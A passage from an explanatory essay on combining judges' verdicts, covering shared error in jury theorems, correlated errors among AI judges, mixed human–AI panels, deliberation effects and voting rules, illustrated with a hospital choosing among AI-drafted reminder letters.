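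Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, proved a jury theorem that allows for such causes. It replaces Condorcet's independence assumption with the assumption that judges are independent *given the problem they face*, including their shared evidence and circumstances. Under this assumption, once we know that a pair contains a misleading warm opening, learning that one judge erred doesn't change the probability that the next judge will err.

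Condorcet's other premise, competence, then needs changing too. Across all pairs of drafts, the hospital's judges are competent, because they are right 60% of the time, but their votes are correlated. Within each kind of pair, their votes are independent, but they are incompetent on the misleading pairs. Condorcet's theorem needs both premises to hold for the same set of questions, and they rarely do. Dietrich and Spiekermann require only a tendency to competence, which means that, for any margin, the judges' chance of being right must exceed 50% by that margin at least as often as it falls below 50% by that margin.

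Under these premises, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below 100% unless the judges are better than a coin toss on every problem. The limit is the probability that judges tend to be right on a problem, plus half the probability that they are equally likely to be right or wrong on it. For the hospital, the limit is 80%. Educating judges also matters under the theorem, whereas it hardly matters under Condorcet's premises because a large enough crowd gets everything right anyway. If training turned a quarter of the misleading pairs into ordinary ones, the limit would rise from 80% to 85%, while adding judges would leave it unchanged.

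For votes, *ρ* is the correlation between one judge being wrong and another being wrong. It doesn't determine the ceiling by itself. In the hospital's case *ρ* is 0.094, so the effective number of judges can't exceed 10.7. But 11 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would produce a correct majority 75% of the time, while the actual ceiling is 80%. The effective number is exact for averaged scores and only a rough summary for votes. The following three mixtures of questions all have an average accuracy of 60% and an error correlation of 0.094:

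| Each judge's chance of being right | Majority of nine | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5% on 80% of pairs, 30% on the rest | 71.4% | 80% |
| 75% on half of the pairs, 45% on the other half | 66.5% | 50% |
| 90% on 20% of pairs, 52.5% on the rest | 64.9% | 100% |

In the middle row, the majority's accuracy peaks at 67% with 11 judges, then falls as more join. Beyond that point, adding judges helps little on the easier half and keeps making the majority worse on the half that slightly misleads people. Dietrich and Spiekermann's "tendency to competence" condition excludes this case. It also excludes the top row, where the majority improves with every added pair of judges, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for larger panels to be more accurate.

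### How agreement misleads

The pilot described earlier, in which several judges score 30 drafts, measures how much the judges agree. Shared error raises agreement and lowers accuracy at the same time, so the pilot makes version B look like the better panel:

| Nine judges | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges' scores | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of the average score | 0.69 | 0.86 |
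| Validity of the average score | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Selection gain | 1.47 | 1.16 |

Reliability counts everything on which the judges agree. In version A they agree only about quality. In version B, half of the variation on which they agree is quality and the other half is the appeal of a warm opening. A second panel from the same hospital would like the same openings, so its scores would closely match those of the first panel. The exact relationship is

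validity = ceiling × √reliability

where the ceiling is the validity of an unlimited panel. For version B, 0.707 × √0.857 = 0.655. The earlier rule that validity is the square root of reliability assumes a ceiling of 1. An analyst who applies it in version B will think that her nine judges achieve 93% of a perfect judge's gain, when they achieve 65%.

The mistake also affects how many judges she recruits. To reach a reliability of 0.75, she needs 12 judges in version A but only five in version B. The five appear to achieve 88% of a perfect judge's gain, about what the 12 achieve, but they actually achieve 62%. Adding more pilot drafts or pilot judges would not help, because she would only be measuring the agreement more precisely.

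A unanimous vote can mislead for the same reason. On a misleading pair, nine judges who are each right 30% of the time are about 2,000 times as likely to agree unanimously on the worse draft as on the better one. Across the 80–20 mixture, about 26% of unanimous verdicts of nine judges are wrong. If the judges were independent and each right 60% of the time, 2.5% would be wrong.

### Bettors who back the favorite

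Betting on American football is a good test of shared error, because many people answer the same question and the game's result shows who was right. Bookmakers set a *point spread*, a handicap for the stronger team. If the New England Patriots are favorites by 6.5 points, a bet on them pays off only if they win by more than that. An accurate spread gives a bet on either team an even chance of winning.

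*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which football fans wagered more than $20,000 over a full season. The researchers shifted the spreads against the favorites, so betting on the underdog was usually the better choice. According to the press release *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans predicted favorites 89% of the time. When the researchers warned bettors about the increased spreads, the bettors still predicted favorites 83% of the time.

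In the Data Colada post *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explained why so many people make the same mistake. Bettors start with an easier question, which team will win the game. Their answer is usually the favorite, and they rarely talk themselves out of that first impression. Each bettor can make this mistake without hearing anyone else's opinion. Pooling these bets by majority vote would make matters worse, because the few who picked the underdog would almost always be outvoted.

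Experience didn't help either, as the bias grew during the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to keep following their intuition. Fans' predictions were unbiased and more accurate when they estimated the difference in points between the two teams instead of choosing a side against the spread. So the crowd had useful knowledge about the games that the betting question didn't elicit. The hospital's judges might likewise do better by estimating how many patients would respond to each draft than by picking their favorite letter, though nobody has tested that here.

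The experiment is stronger evidence that judges can share errors than that they often do, because the researchers chose a task on which they expected people's intuitions to fail and moved the spreads so that picks based on those intuitions would tend to lose.

### Panels of AI judges

Researchers can give an AI model thousands of questions with known answers, so they have measured error correlations among AI judges in more detail than among people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took as correct the most common of 100 people's answers to each question, which came from an existing dataset.

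On 1,000 such questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, allowing for differences in question difficulty, their majority was right about 94% of the time.

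All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. They were unanimous on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Using models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges improved the result by only 0.2 percentage points, and other weighting schemes gave little or unstable improvement.

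Kohli estimated that a human panel was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the main dataset and two similar ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel. For the human figures, Kohli drew ten answers to each question from the existing 100 and treated the people who gave them as interchangeable, instead of using a fixed panel that answered every question. The human estimates correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so even by this generous measure a human panel is worth only about half as many independent judges as it has members.

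The measure favors human panels because the human majority also defined the correct answer. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading counted as correct, and a model that read it properly was marked wrong. On a two-option question, more than half of the 100 people are right by definition unless there is a tie, so a large enough human panel would score 100%. These figures therefore can't reveal errors that most people share. Similarly, if a hospital defined the best letters as the ones 100 staff members preferred, its results would show no bias toward warm openings even if most of the staff had one.

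The low figure for AI judges doesn't depend on this problem. Kohli also tested the nine models on a benchmark with fixed correct answers, in which a judge chooses the better of two AI responses, and together they were worth 2.0 independent judges. But Kohli had no human panel for that benchmark, so how much error people share when choosing between AI responses is still unknown.

Kohli's panel contained models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on a similar benchmark and found that better judges can share more of their errors. Five small models, each given two sets of instructions, formed a panel of ten judges with an error correlation of 0.21, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time,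 but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

Their results also show why a panel with a higher effective number isn't always more accurate. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones had an effective number of 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%. The effective number measures how far judges' errors cancel, which matters less when the judges make few errors.

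Asking the same judge repeatedly is the extreme case of shared error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had one small model judge each of 419 difficult pairs up to five times, with some randomness in its answers. The verdict was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For models of that family, the error correlation between repeated votes was at least 0.94. At a correlation of 0.94, five votes are worth about 1.05 independent votes.

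Yang and colleagues also checked whether the theory predicts the accuracy of such panels. They assumed, much as Dietrich and Spiekermann do, that votes on a given question are independent but that the chance of being right varies between questions. Their predictions of the panel's accuracy on these pairs were typically off by 0.8 percentage points when they used the measured correlation, and by 7.8 when they assumed full independence.

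People differ from one another more than repeated answers from one model do, and probably more than models trained on much of the same text. Correlations among AI judges' errors are therefore a poor guide to how correlated the errors of nine hospital employees would be. The only way to measure that is to compare the employees' judgments with more reliable ones.

### How to check for shared error

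The check requires a set of proposals whose quality becomes known later, or which someone can assess by a better method. For the hospital it could work like this:

1. Draw 30 drafts at random from those the AI produces, including drafts that the panel would reject. Past winners are unsuitable, because the panel chose them partly for the very features it overrates.
2. Ask several judges to score every draft separately, before anyone knows how the drafts perform.
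3. Send each draft to a randomly chosen group of patients and record the share who turn up.
4. Calculate *r*, the average correlation between two judges' scores, and *v*, the average correlation between one judge's scores and attendance.
5. Compare *r* with *v*<sup>2</sup>. If the judges' errors are unrelated, two judges agree only because both respond to quality, and *r* equals *v*<sup>2</sup>. A higher *r* points to shared error.
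6. Find the drafts that the panel overrated and underrated most, given their attendance, and look for features they have in common.

Step 5 also gives the error correlation:

*ρ* = (*r* − *v*<sup>2</sup>) / (1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)

In version A, *r* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.447, so *v*<sup>2</sup> is also 0.2 and the error correlation is zero. In version B, *v* is the same but *r* is 0.4, so the error correlation is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The ceiling on validity in version B is *v*/√*r* = 0.447/0.632 = 0.707. The hospital can use this ceiling to work out whether more judges are worth having.

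Thirty drafts are enough to detect a shared error as large as this one, if the hospital measures quality precisely. The average score of five judges in version B has a correlation of 0.62 with quality, and the 95% confidence interval from 30 drafts runs from about 0.33 to 0.80. Based on the judges' agreement alone, the hospital would have expected a correlation of 0.88, which lies outside the interval. Estimating the error correlation accurately takes more drafts. Kohli's estimates for AI judges stabilized at about 200 to 300 questions.

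Measuring quality precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose about 80% of patients normally turn up, and the hospital divides a year's 10,000 reminders among the 30 drafts. Each draft then goes to 333 patients, and chance alone shifts its attendance rate by about 2.2 percentage points, slightly more than the real differences between drafts. This lowers *v* from 0.447 to about 0.30. In version A, the formula would then give an error correlation of 0.12, even though the judges share no error. Errors in measured quality look like shared error because they count against every judge at once. Hossain and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they deliberately reversed up to 10% of their reference answers, which raised the measured correlation from 0.208 to 0.226.

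The analyst can correct for luck by splitting each draft's patients into two random halves and checking how well the two attendance figures agree. She uses that agreement in the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full attendance figures, then divides *v* by the square root of the reliability. Here the reliability is about 0.45, and 0.30/√0.45 gives the original 0.447. But the corrected figure will be imprecise because the data contain so much luck, and a hospital of this size would do better to run the test together with several other hospitals.

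For many proposals the outcome will never be known, so a better method of assessment has to stand in for it. For example, running a program is a better test than reading its code, and a biopsy is better than a mammogram. The method must not share the judges' mistake. If the hospital asked a senior communications officer for the "true" quality of each draft, and she liked warm openings as the judges do, the hospital would find little shared error and think the panel more accurate than it is.

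If warm openings turn up at the top of the list of overrated drafts, the obvious remedy is to tell the judges. That remedy is worth testing before relying on it, because warning the football bettors moved them only from 89% to 83%, while asking them a different question removed the bias.

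## Choosing the judges and deciding whether they may confer

Who sits on a panel largely determines how much error its members share. Suppose two clinic managers vote on pairs of drafts and the hospital wants to add a third judge. The third vote affects the result only when the first two split, so the third judge's accuracy on those pairs matters more than her overall accuracy.

Suppose two managers are each right on 75% of pairs of drafts. They both pick the better draft in 65% of pairs, both pick the worse one in 15%, and disagree on the other 20%. The pairs they disagree on are probably hard for anyone with their background, so suppose a third manager would be right on only half of them. The majority would then be right on 65% + 10% = 75% of pairs, no better than one manager alone. Replacing the third manager with a receptionist who is right on only 65% of pairs, but equally often on every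 kind of pair, would raise the figure to 65% + 0.65 × 20% = 78%.

### Better judges or different ones

Averaged scores behave the same way. In version B of the hospital example, each judge's errors have a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from a shared liking for warm openings. A new judge adds to the variance of the panel's summed errors the variance of her own errors plus twice their covariance with the errors of each judge already on the panel. If the panel has *n* judges, another colleague who likes warm openings adds 4 + 2*n*. An outsider whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's adds only her own error variance, so she is the better choice whenever that variance is below 4 + 2*n*.

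On a panel of two, the limit is 8, twice a colleague's error variance. On a panel of eight, it is 20, five times a colleague's. The more like-minded judges a panel already has, the less accurate an outsider can be and still improve it more than another colleague would. For two judges who are considering a third, the gains from 16 drafts are:

| Third judge | Gain when judging alone | Panel's gain |
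|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.94 |
| Colleague who also likes warm openings (error variance 4) | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Outsider with unrelated errors (error variance 6) | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Outsider with unrelated errors (error variance 12) | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Colleague who dislikes warm openings (error variance 4) | 0.79 | 1.22 |

The colleague in the last row underrates warm openings by as much as the other two overrate them. That panel of three chooses about as well as 25 judges who all like warm openings.

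Such people are hard to identify from a staff list. A difference in profession, age or education only suggests that someone's errors will differ. A receptionist who takes calls from patients who missed appointments may know something that managers don't, or may have picked up the managers' taste in letters. If the hospital has tested 30 drafts on patients, it can check by comparing each candidate's errors on those drafts with those of the current judges.

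A hospital with such records could also recruit by past accuracy. In 2014 the psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a compromise between following the best judge and averaging everyone. They rank judges by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on several recent judgments, and average the judgments of the top five, whom they call a "select crowd". They tested this in simulations and on 90 existing datasets. Following one judge and averaging the whole crowd each did badly in some settings, while select crowds of five were accurate in a wide range of settings. Dropping the weakest judges removes a lot of noise, and keeping five limits the harm if one of them was merely lucky.

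Luck can badly distort rankings based on short records. Suppose one employee is right on 65% of pairs and another on 55%. After ten pairs with known results, the weaker one has the higher score 24% of the time and ties 16% of the time. Even after 100 pairs, the weaker one is ahead about 6% of the time. A hospital that has tested only a handful of letters can't rank its staff with any confidence, and would do better to average all their judgments.

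Selecting judges by accuracy can also fail when their records are long, because the top five may be accurate for the same reason and so make the same mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, raise this concern about panels of AI models chosen for high scores on a standard test. A record from one task also may not carry over to another. Someone who predicts well which reminder letters work may be poor at judging invitations to a vaccination clinic.

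Without any records, a judge's agreement with other judges can substitute for accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that this can work when individuals do better than chance, because accurate judges then agree with one another more often on the right answer. It would be risky in version B, since the employees who agree most with their colleagues may just be the ones who like warm openings most.

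### AI models as members of the panel

An AI judge is cheap, and it may make different errors from those that a panel of colleagues shares. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI review of a research paper at 5.8 cents.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, compared 136 members of the public with four AI models on photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as spoiled food or a dented car. Some photographs were real, and six image generators had produced the others. The researchers recorded who was right on each image. These records correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between the human participants and any one model.

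People and models also made different kinds of errors. No model called a real photograph fake, but on average the models caught only 44% of the fakes. People caught 65% of the fakes but wrongly rejected 36% of the real photographs. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with fresh tomatoes. All four models accepted it, and GPT-5.1 explained that the textures and lighting looked natural. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

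All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. On 18.8% of the images, people were right where most models were wrong, and on 10.4%, models were right where most people were wrong. Both groups failed on another 15.2%.

The correlations probably exaggerate how different people and models are. Each image had only two or three human judgments on average, and random variation in so few answers lowers any correlation with them. The comparison also treats the participants as a single rater, so it doesn't measure how strongly two people's errors correlate.

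#### How many people a model is worth

*Rater equivalence* is the number of people whose average judgment is as informative as an AI model's. To measure it, researchers set aside some human ratings as a reference, then find how many other people's ratings they must average to predict the reference as well as the model does.

Averaging *k* people multiplies one person's correlation with the reference by √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)), where *r* is the correlation between two people's ratings. If the model's correlation with the reference is *a* times one person's, then setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives

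rater equivalence = *a*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*<sup>2</sup>*r*)

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives figures for a rough calculation, based on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. One human reviewer's rating correlated at 0.25 with the average of two others, which implies a correlation of about 0.19 between two individual reviewers. The correlations for twenty AI models ranged from 0.13 to 0.53, with a median of 0.35. For the median model, *a* is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, so the formula makes it equivalent to about 2.5 human reviewers, while the weakest model is equivalent to about a quarter of a reviewer.

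Estimates of how many human reviewers a model is worth are imprecise. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.44 against 0.23 for a single reviewer, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so the model could be worth one reviewer or a great many. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a simpler comparison that doesn't estimate this number. GPT-5 rated how well advertisements would fit the surrounding text, and its ratings tracked the group's average better than those of 29 of the 36 human raters.

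Several models together are worth much less than the sum of their individual values. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences, and compared the results with the recorded human reviews. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' about as well as another person's did, but all eight models together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and even their combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The researchers tried six remedies, including using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

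Rater equivalence differs from the effective number of judges because it compares a model with real people, who share errors too. It also uses human ratings as the standard, so if reviewers all overrate polished prose, a model that does the same gets credit for it. Nor does a model get credit for finding a flaw that nobody else noticed. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that the main measure of missed weaknesses in this experiment had that limitation.

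AI models can score the same work quite differently. The six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. But these correlations don't measure how often the reviewers make the same errors, since two inaccurate judges can disagree about nearly everything and still share a mistake.

#### How many seats to give them

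Abels and Lenaerts tested mixed panels of people and models on news headlines. Some headlines were genuine, and in others the researchers had swapped groups such as men and women. Averaging several models could make bias worse, because the models tended to lean the same way. The mixed panels were more accurate than panels of only people or only models, and they reduced bias to negligible levels. The models were more accurate individually, and the people were more varied.

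The ratio of AI judges to people matters, however. Suppose AI judges, each as accurate as a colleague, join five of the colleagues in version B, and the models' errors correlate at 0.75 with one another and not at all with the people's. The five colleagues alone gain 1.10. Adding one model raises the gain to 1.18, and adding three raises it to 1.22. With eight models the gain falls to 1.14, because the models then outweigh the people and tend to make the same errors.

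Even these gains are probably too high, because they assume that people and models share no errors. A cautious hospital could average its AI judges' scores and count the result as one judge. With eight models, this gives a gain of 1.19 under the same assumptions.

An AI judge can also help decide when to ask a second person. The procedure that Berger and colleagues evaluated, the hybrid confirmation tree, starts with a person and an AI model who choose between two options separately. If they agree, their choice stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. With *h* for the probability that a person is right and *m* for the model's, and with independent errors,

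probability that the tree is right = *hm* + *h* × (*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*))

The first term covers cases where the person and the model are both right. The second covers disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If each person is right 70% of the time:

| Accuracy of the AI model alone | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tree | 74.2% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 86.8% |
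| Average number of people needed | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

A majority vote of three people is right 78.4% of the time. It needs 2.42 people on average if the third is called only when the first two disagree. With a model as accurate as a person, the tree matches the vote's accuracy and needs one fewer person on average. If the model is right 80% of the time, the tree is more accurate than either the vote or the model alone. A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate alone than the tree is, because two mistaken people can overrule the model in the tree.

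Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and reduced costs by 28–44%. The advantage shrinks when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree on a wrong answer and the second person is not consulted.

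The tree suits a choice between two drafts better than a choice among 16. With 16 letters, the manager in version A and an equally accurate model would rarely pick the same one, so the hospital would nearly always need the second person, who might well prefer a third letter.

#### When the judge is related to the proposer

The AI model that judges the drafts may be the one that wrote them, or a closely related model. If the same model wrote all 16 drafts, a general bias toward its style does no harm, because it raises all the scores equally. But the judge can choose badly if its bias favors some drafts over others, or if it shares an error with the writing model. For example, if the drafts rely on the false assumption that patients read letters to the end, a related judge may make the same error and approve drafts that put the appointment date last.

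A general preference matters when some of the proposals come from people. The ICML 2026 position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having an AI model rewrite a research paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

The same concern affects research on how good AI reviewers are. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, concluded that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of those measures used ChatGPT to compare human reviews with Claude Opus's, and that AI models think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, which answers part of the objection. Li replies that editors who hadn't studied the papers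 closely couldn't judge the scientific depth of the reviews.

As Kohli's panel showed, using a judge from another company is a weak safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger, more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even across companies and designs. In one set of tests, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

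A related judge is not always worse, either. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught only 7% of the fakes from Google's strongest image generator, but GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL caught even fewer, at 1.5% and 1%. The hospital should test an AI judge on drafts with known results instead of relying on which company made it.

### Whether the judges should talk

Judges who confer can spread both knowledge and mistakes. The receptionist may know that patients confuse two clinics with similar names, and sharing this would change how everyone reads the fourth draft. But the manager may also wrongly persuade everyone that the seventh draft is charming.

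In an experiment on the second danger, published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people in Switzerland to estimate facts such as crime figures five times in a row. Between rounds, some participants saw the others' estimates or the average, while a comparison group saw neither. Among those who saw them, estimates converged, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. Participants also became more confident. In the model's terms, seeing other people's estimates had turned individual errors into shared ones.

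Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2018, from a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Participants first worked alone on general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

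Two differences between the experiments probably explain their results. Lorenz's participants saw numbers without reasons, so they could move toward the crowd but couldn't tell who knew something useful. Navajas's participants could explain how they had reached their estimates. They also talked in many separate groups, so a mistake that spread through one group didn't reach the others, and averaging across groups could still cancel it. A hospital that puts all nine judges around one table loses the benefit of separate groups, but it could keep some of it by forming three groups of three.

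*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a task closer to judging AI output than estimating the height of a tower. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. In most of the experiments, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and they chose again.

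In the basic experiment, reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants who were about to discuss the question with others are also included, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. The researchers then regrouped these participants' answers to simulate voting. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by each person's stated confidence were right 65.3%.

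Pooling added 1.2 percentage points, or 4.0 with confidence weights, which is much less than the debate added. If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. Shared errors may explain the shortfall, since the same false argument could convince everyone judging a question, but it may also be chance. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, in which case a difference of four points is about three groups.

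Discussion did not improve individual accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% before the conversation to 62.2% after it. These groups could argue just as Navajas's groups could. But the two AI debaters had already presented the arguments to everyone, and the participants were not experts, so they may have had little left to tell each other. If that is the explanation, discussion should help more when the judges bring different knowledge.

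Carro and colleagues also let AI judges confer, after instructing some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. On panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell. But panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by conferring. Human judges may behave differently, but these results are some reason not to require a panel to reach consensus.

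### What everyone reads first

Judges who never meet can still be influenced by the same source. If the AI system presents its 16 drafts with a summary, a ranking or a recommended choice, any mistake in that material reaches every judge before they start judging.

Suppose the AI shows its own scores for the drafts, and these are exactly as accurate as one judge's in version A, with unrelated errors. Each judge moves a third of the way from her own score toward the AI's. The hospital could instead hide the AI's scores from the judges and add them to the average as if they came from one more judge. The gains compare as follows:

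| | One person | Nine people | Correlation between two people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI's scores | 0.79 | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| Each person sees the AI's scores first | 0.98 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
| AI's scores count as one more judge | 1.02 | 1.49 | 0.20 |

Seeing the AI's scores improves a single judge's choice but makes a panel of nine choose worse, because the AI's errors get a weight of one third in the average and the other judges can't cancel them. The same scores improve the panel's choice if they are included in the average separately, with a weight of one tenth. A hospital that tested the AI's recommendations on individual employees would conclude that they help, and it would see its panel agree more than before.

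Experiments with AI judges support the same conclusion, although none is decisive. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, nine AI models read the reviews of papers submitted to a conference and decided whether the conference should accept each paper. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when AI models wrote the reviews, and on 5.8% when people did. The comparison is biased toward the human reviews, because the conference's decision makers had read them.

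In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight AI systems corrupted records to repair. When all eight received the same corrupted version of each record instead of separately drawn ones, the average failure rate rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study is self-published and did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so these figures are only suggestive.

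Judges can also bring in a common source themselves. If five judges each ask a chatbot what it thinks of the drafts, the panel may count one opinion five times. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same research paper have become less independent, in content as well as wording. The overlap rose even between reviews that an AI detector did not flag, though it is still unknown how much of that rise comes from AI use that leaves no trace.

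### A procedure for running the panel

The hospital can combine these precautions as follows:

1. **Remove the AI's opinions from the material.** Judges should receive the drafts without scores, rankings or recommendations. If the proposals are too long to read in full, give different judges summaries from different sources, so that a misleading summary affects only some of them.
2. **Shuffle the order separately for each judge.** If everyone reads the same draft last, everyone's fatigue counts against it. Shuffling turns this shared error into individual errors.
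3. **Have each judge score every draft alone.** Ask for a score and a short reason, and rule out both conferring and chatbots. Put each judge's name on the scores, since people who expect colleagues to catch mistakes may read less carefully.
4. **Record the scores before anyone sees another judge's.** Then combine them, along with the score from any AI judge. If one draft is clearly ahead or the judges all have much the same knowledge, the hospital can stop here and choose.
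5. **Discuss a shortlist, if there is a reason to.** Use separate small groups where the panel is large enough. Start with facts that others may not know, and keep the first scores and averages hidden. The groups don't need to agree.
6. **Have each judge score the shortlist again, alone.** A judge who has heard a good argument can now act on it, and one who was only being polite in the meeting can ignore it. These second scores decide the choice.
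7. **Keep both sets of scores.** When the first and second scores favor different letters, the hospital can send each letter to a random half of the patients. After enough such cases, it will know whether the discussions are worth the staff's time.

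## Turning several judgments into one choice

Nine judges have now scored 16 drafts, and the hospital has to choose one letter to send. If it had instead asked each judge to vote for one draft, mark every acceptable draft or rank all 16, the same nine people might have chosen a different letter.

The best rule depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) treat each vote as a noisy report of which option is best. An *error model* gives the probability of each possible vote, given which option is best. A rule is a *maximum likelihood estimator* for an error model if it always picks the option that would make the judges' votes most probable if it were best. If errors can depend on one another in any way, every rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some error model, so Conitzer and Sandholm consider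 only independent errors.

### Votes, ticks and scores

*Plurality* gives each judge one vote and picks the draft with the most votes. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) notes that this is the maximum likelihood choice if every judge picks the best draft with the same probability *p* and each of the others with the same lower probability *w*. If a draft gets *v* of the *n* votes, the probability of the observed votes, assuming that draft is the best, is proportional to *p*<sup>*v*</sup>*w*<sup>*n*−*v*</sup>, which rises with *v*.

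Suppose each of nine judges picks the best of the 16 drafts 20% of the time and each of the others 5.3% of the time. If the hospital breaks ties by lot, plurality voting selects the best draft about 41% of the time. A quarter of those successes are ties that the best draft won by lot.

List and Goodin proved that if each judge is more likely to pick the best option than any other single option, the best option is the most likely winner of a plurality vote, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the panel grows. This holds even if each judge's chance of picking the best option is below the 50% that Condorcet's theorem requires. But the panel may have to be large. If each judge has a 35% chance of picking the best of five options, and 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% chances of picking the others, the best option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 judges and 88% of the time with 51 judges.

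If a judge can't decide between three of the drafts, casting one vote discards much of what she knows. *Approval voting* lets her tick all three, and the draft with the most ticks wins. The winner is the maximum likelihood choice for the best draft if each judge ticks the best draft with a fixed probability above one half, leaves every other draft unticked with that same probability, and judges each draft independently.

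Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) argue in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* that short lists should get more weight, since a judge who knows the answer has no reason to tick many options. In their model, a judge with accuracy *p* ticks (*m* − 1) − (*m* − 2)*p* of *m* options on average, so the number of ticks gives a rough estimate of *p*. With 16 drafts, a judge who ticks three has an estimated accuracy of 86% and one who ticks six has 64%, so the shorter list counts three times as much. On three sets of image-labeling tasks, this rule beat plain approval voting for animals and languages but not for textures. The rule can fail if many poorly informed judges confidently tick only one draft while the experts tick several.

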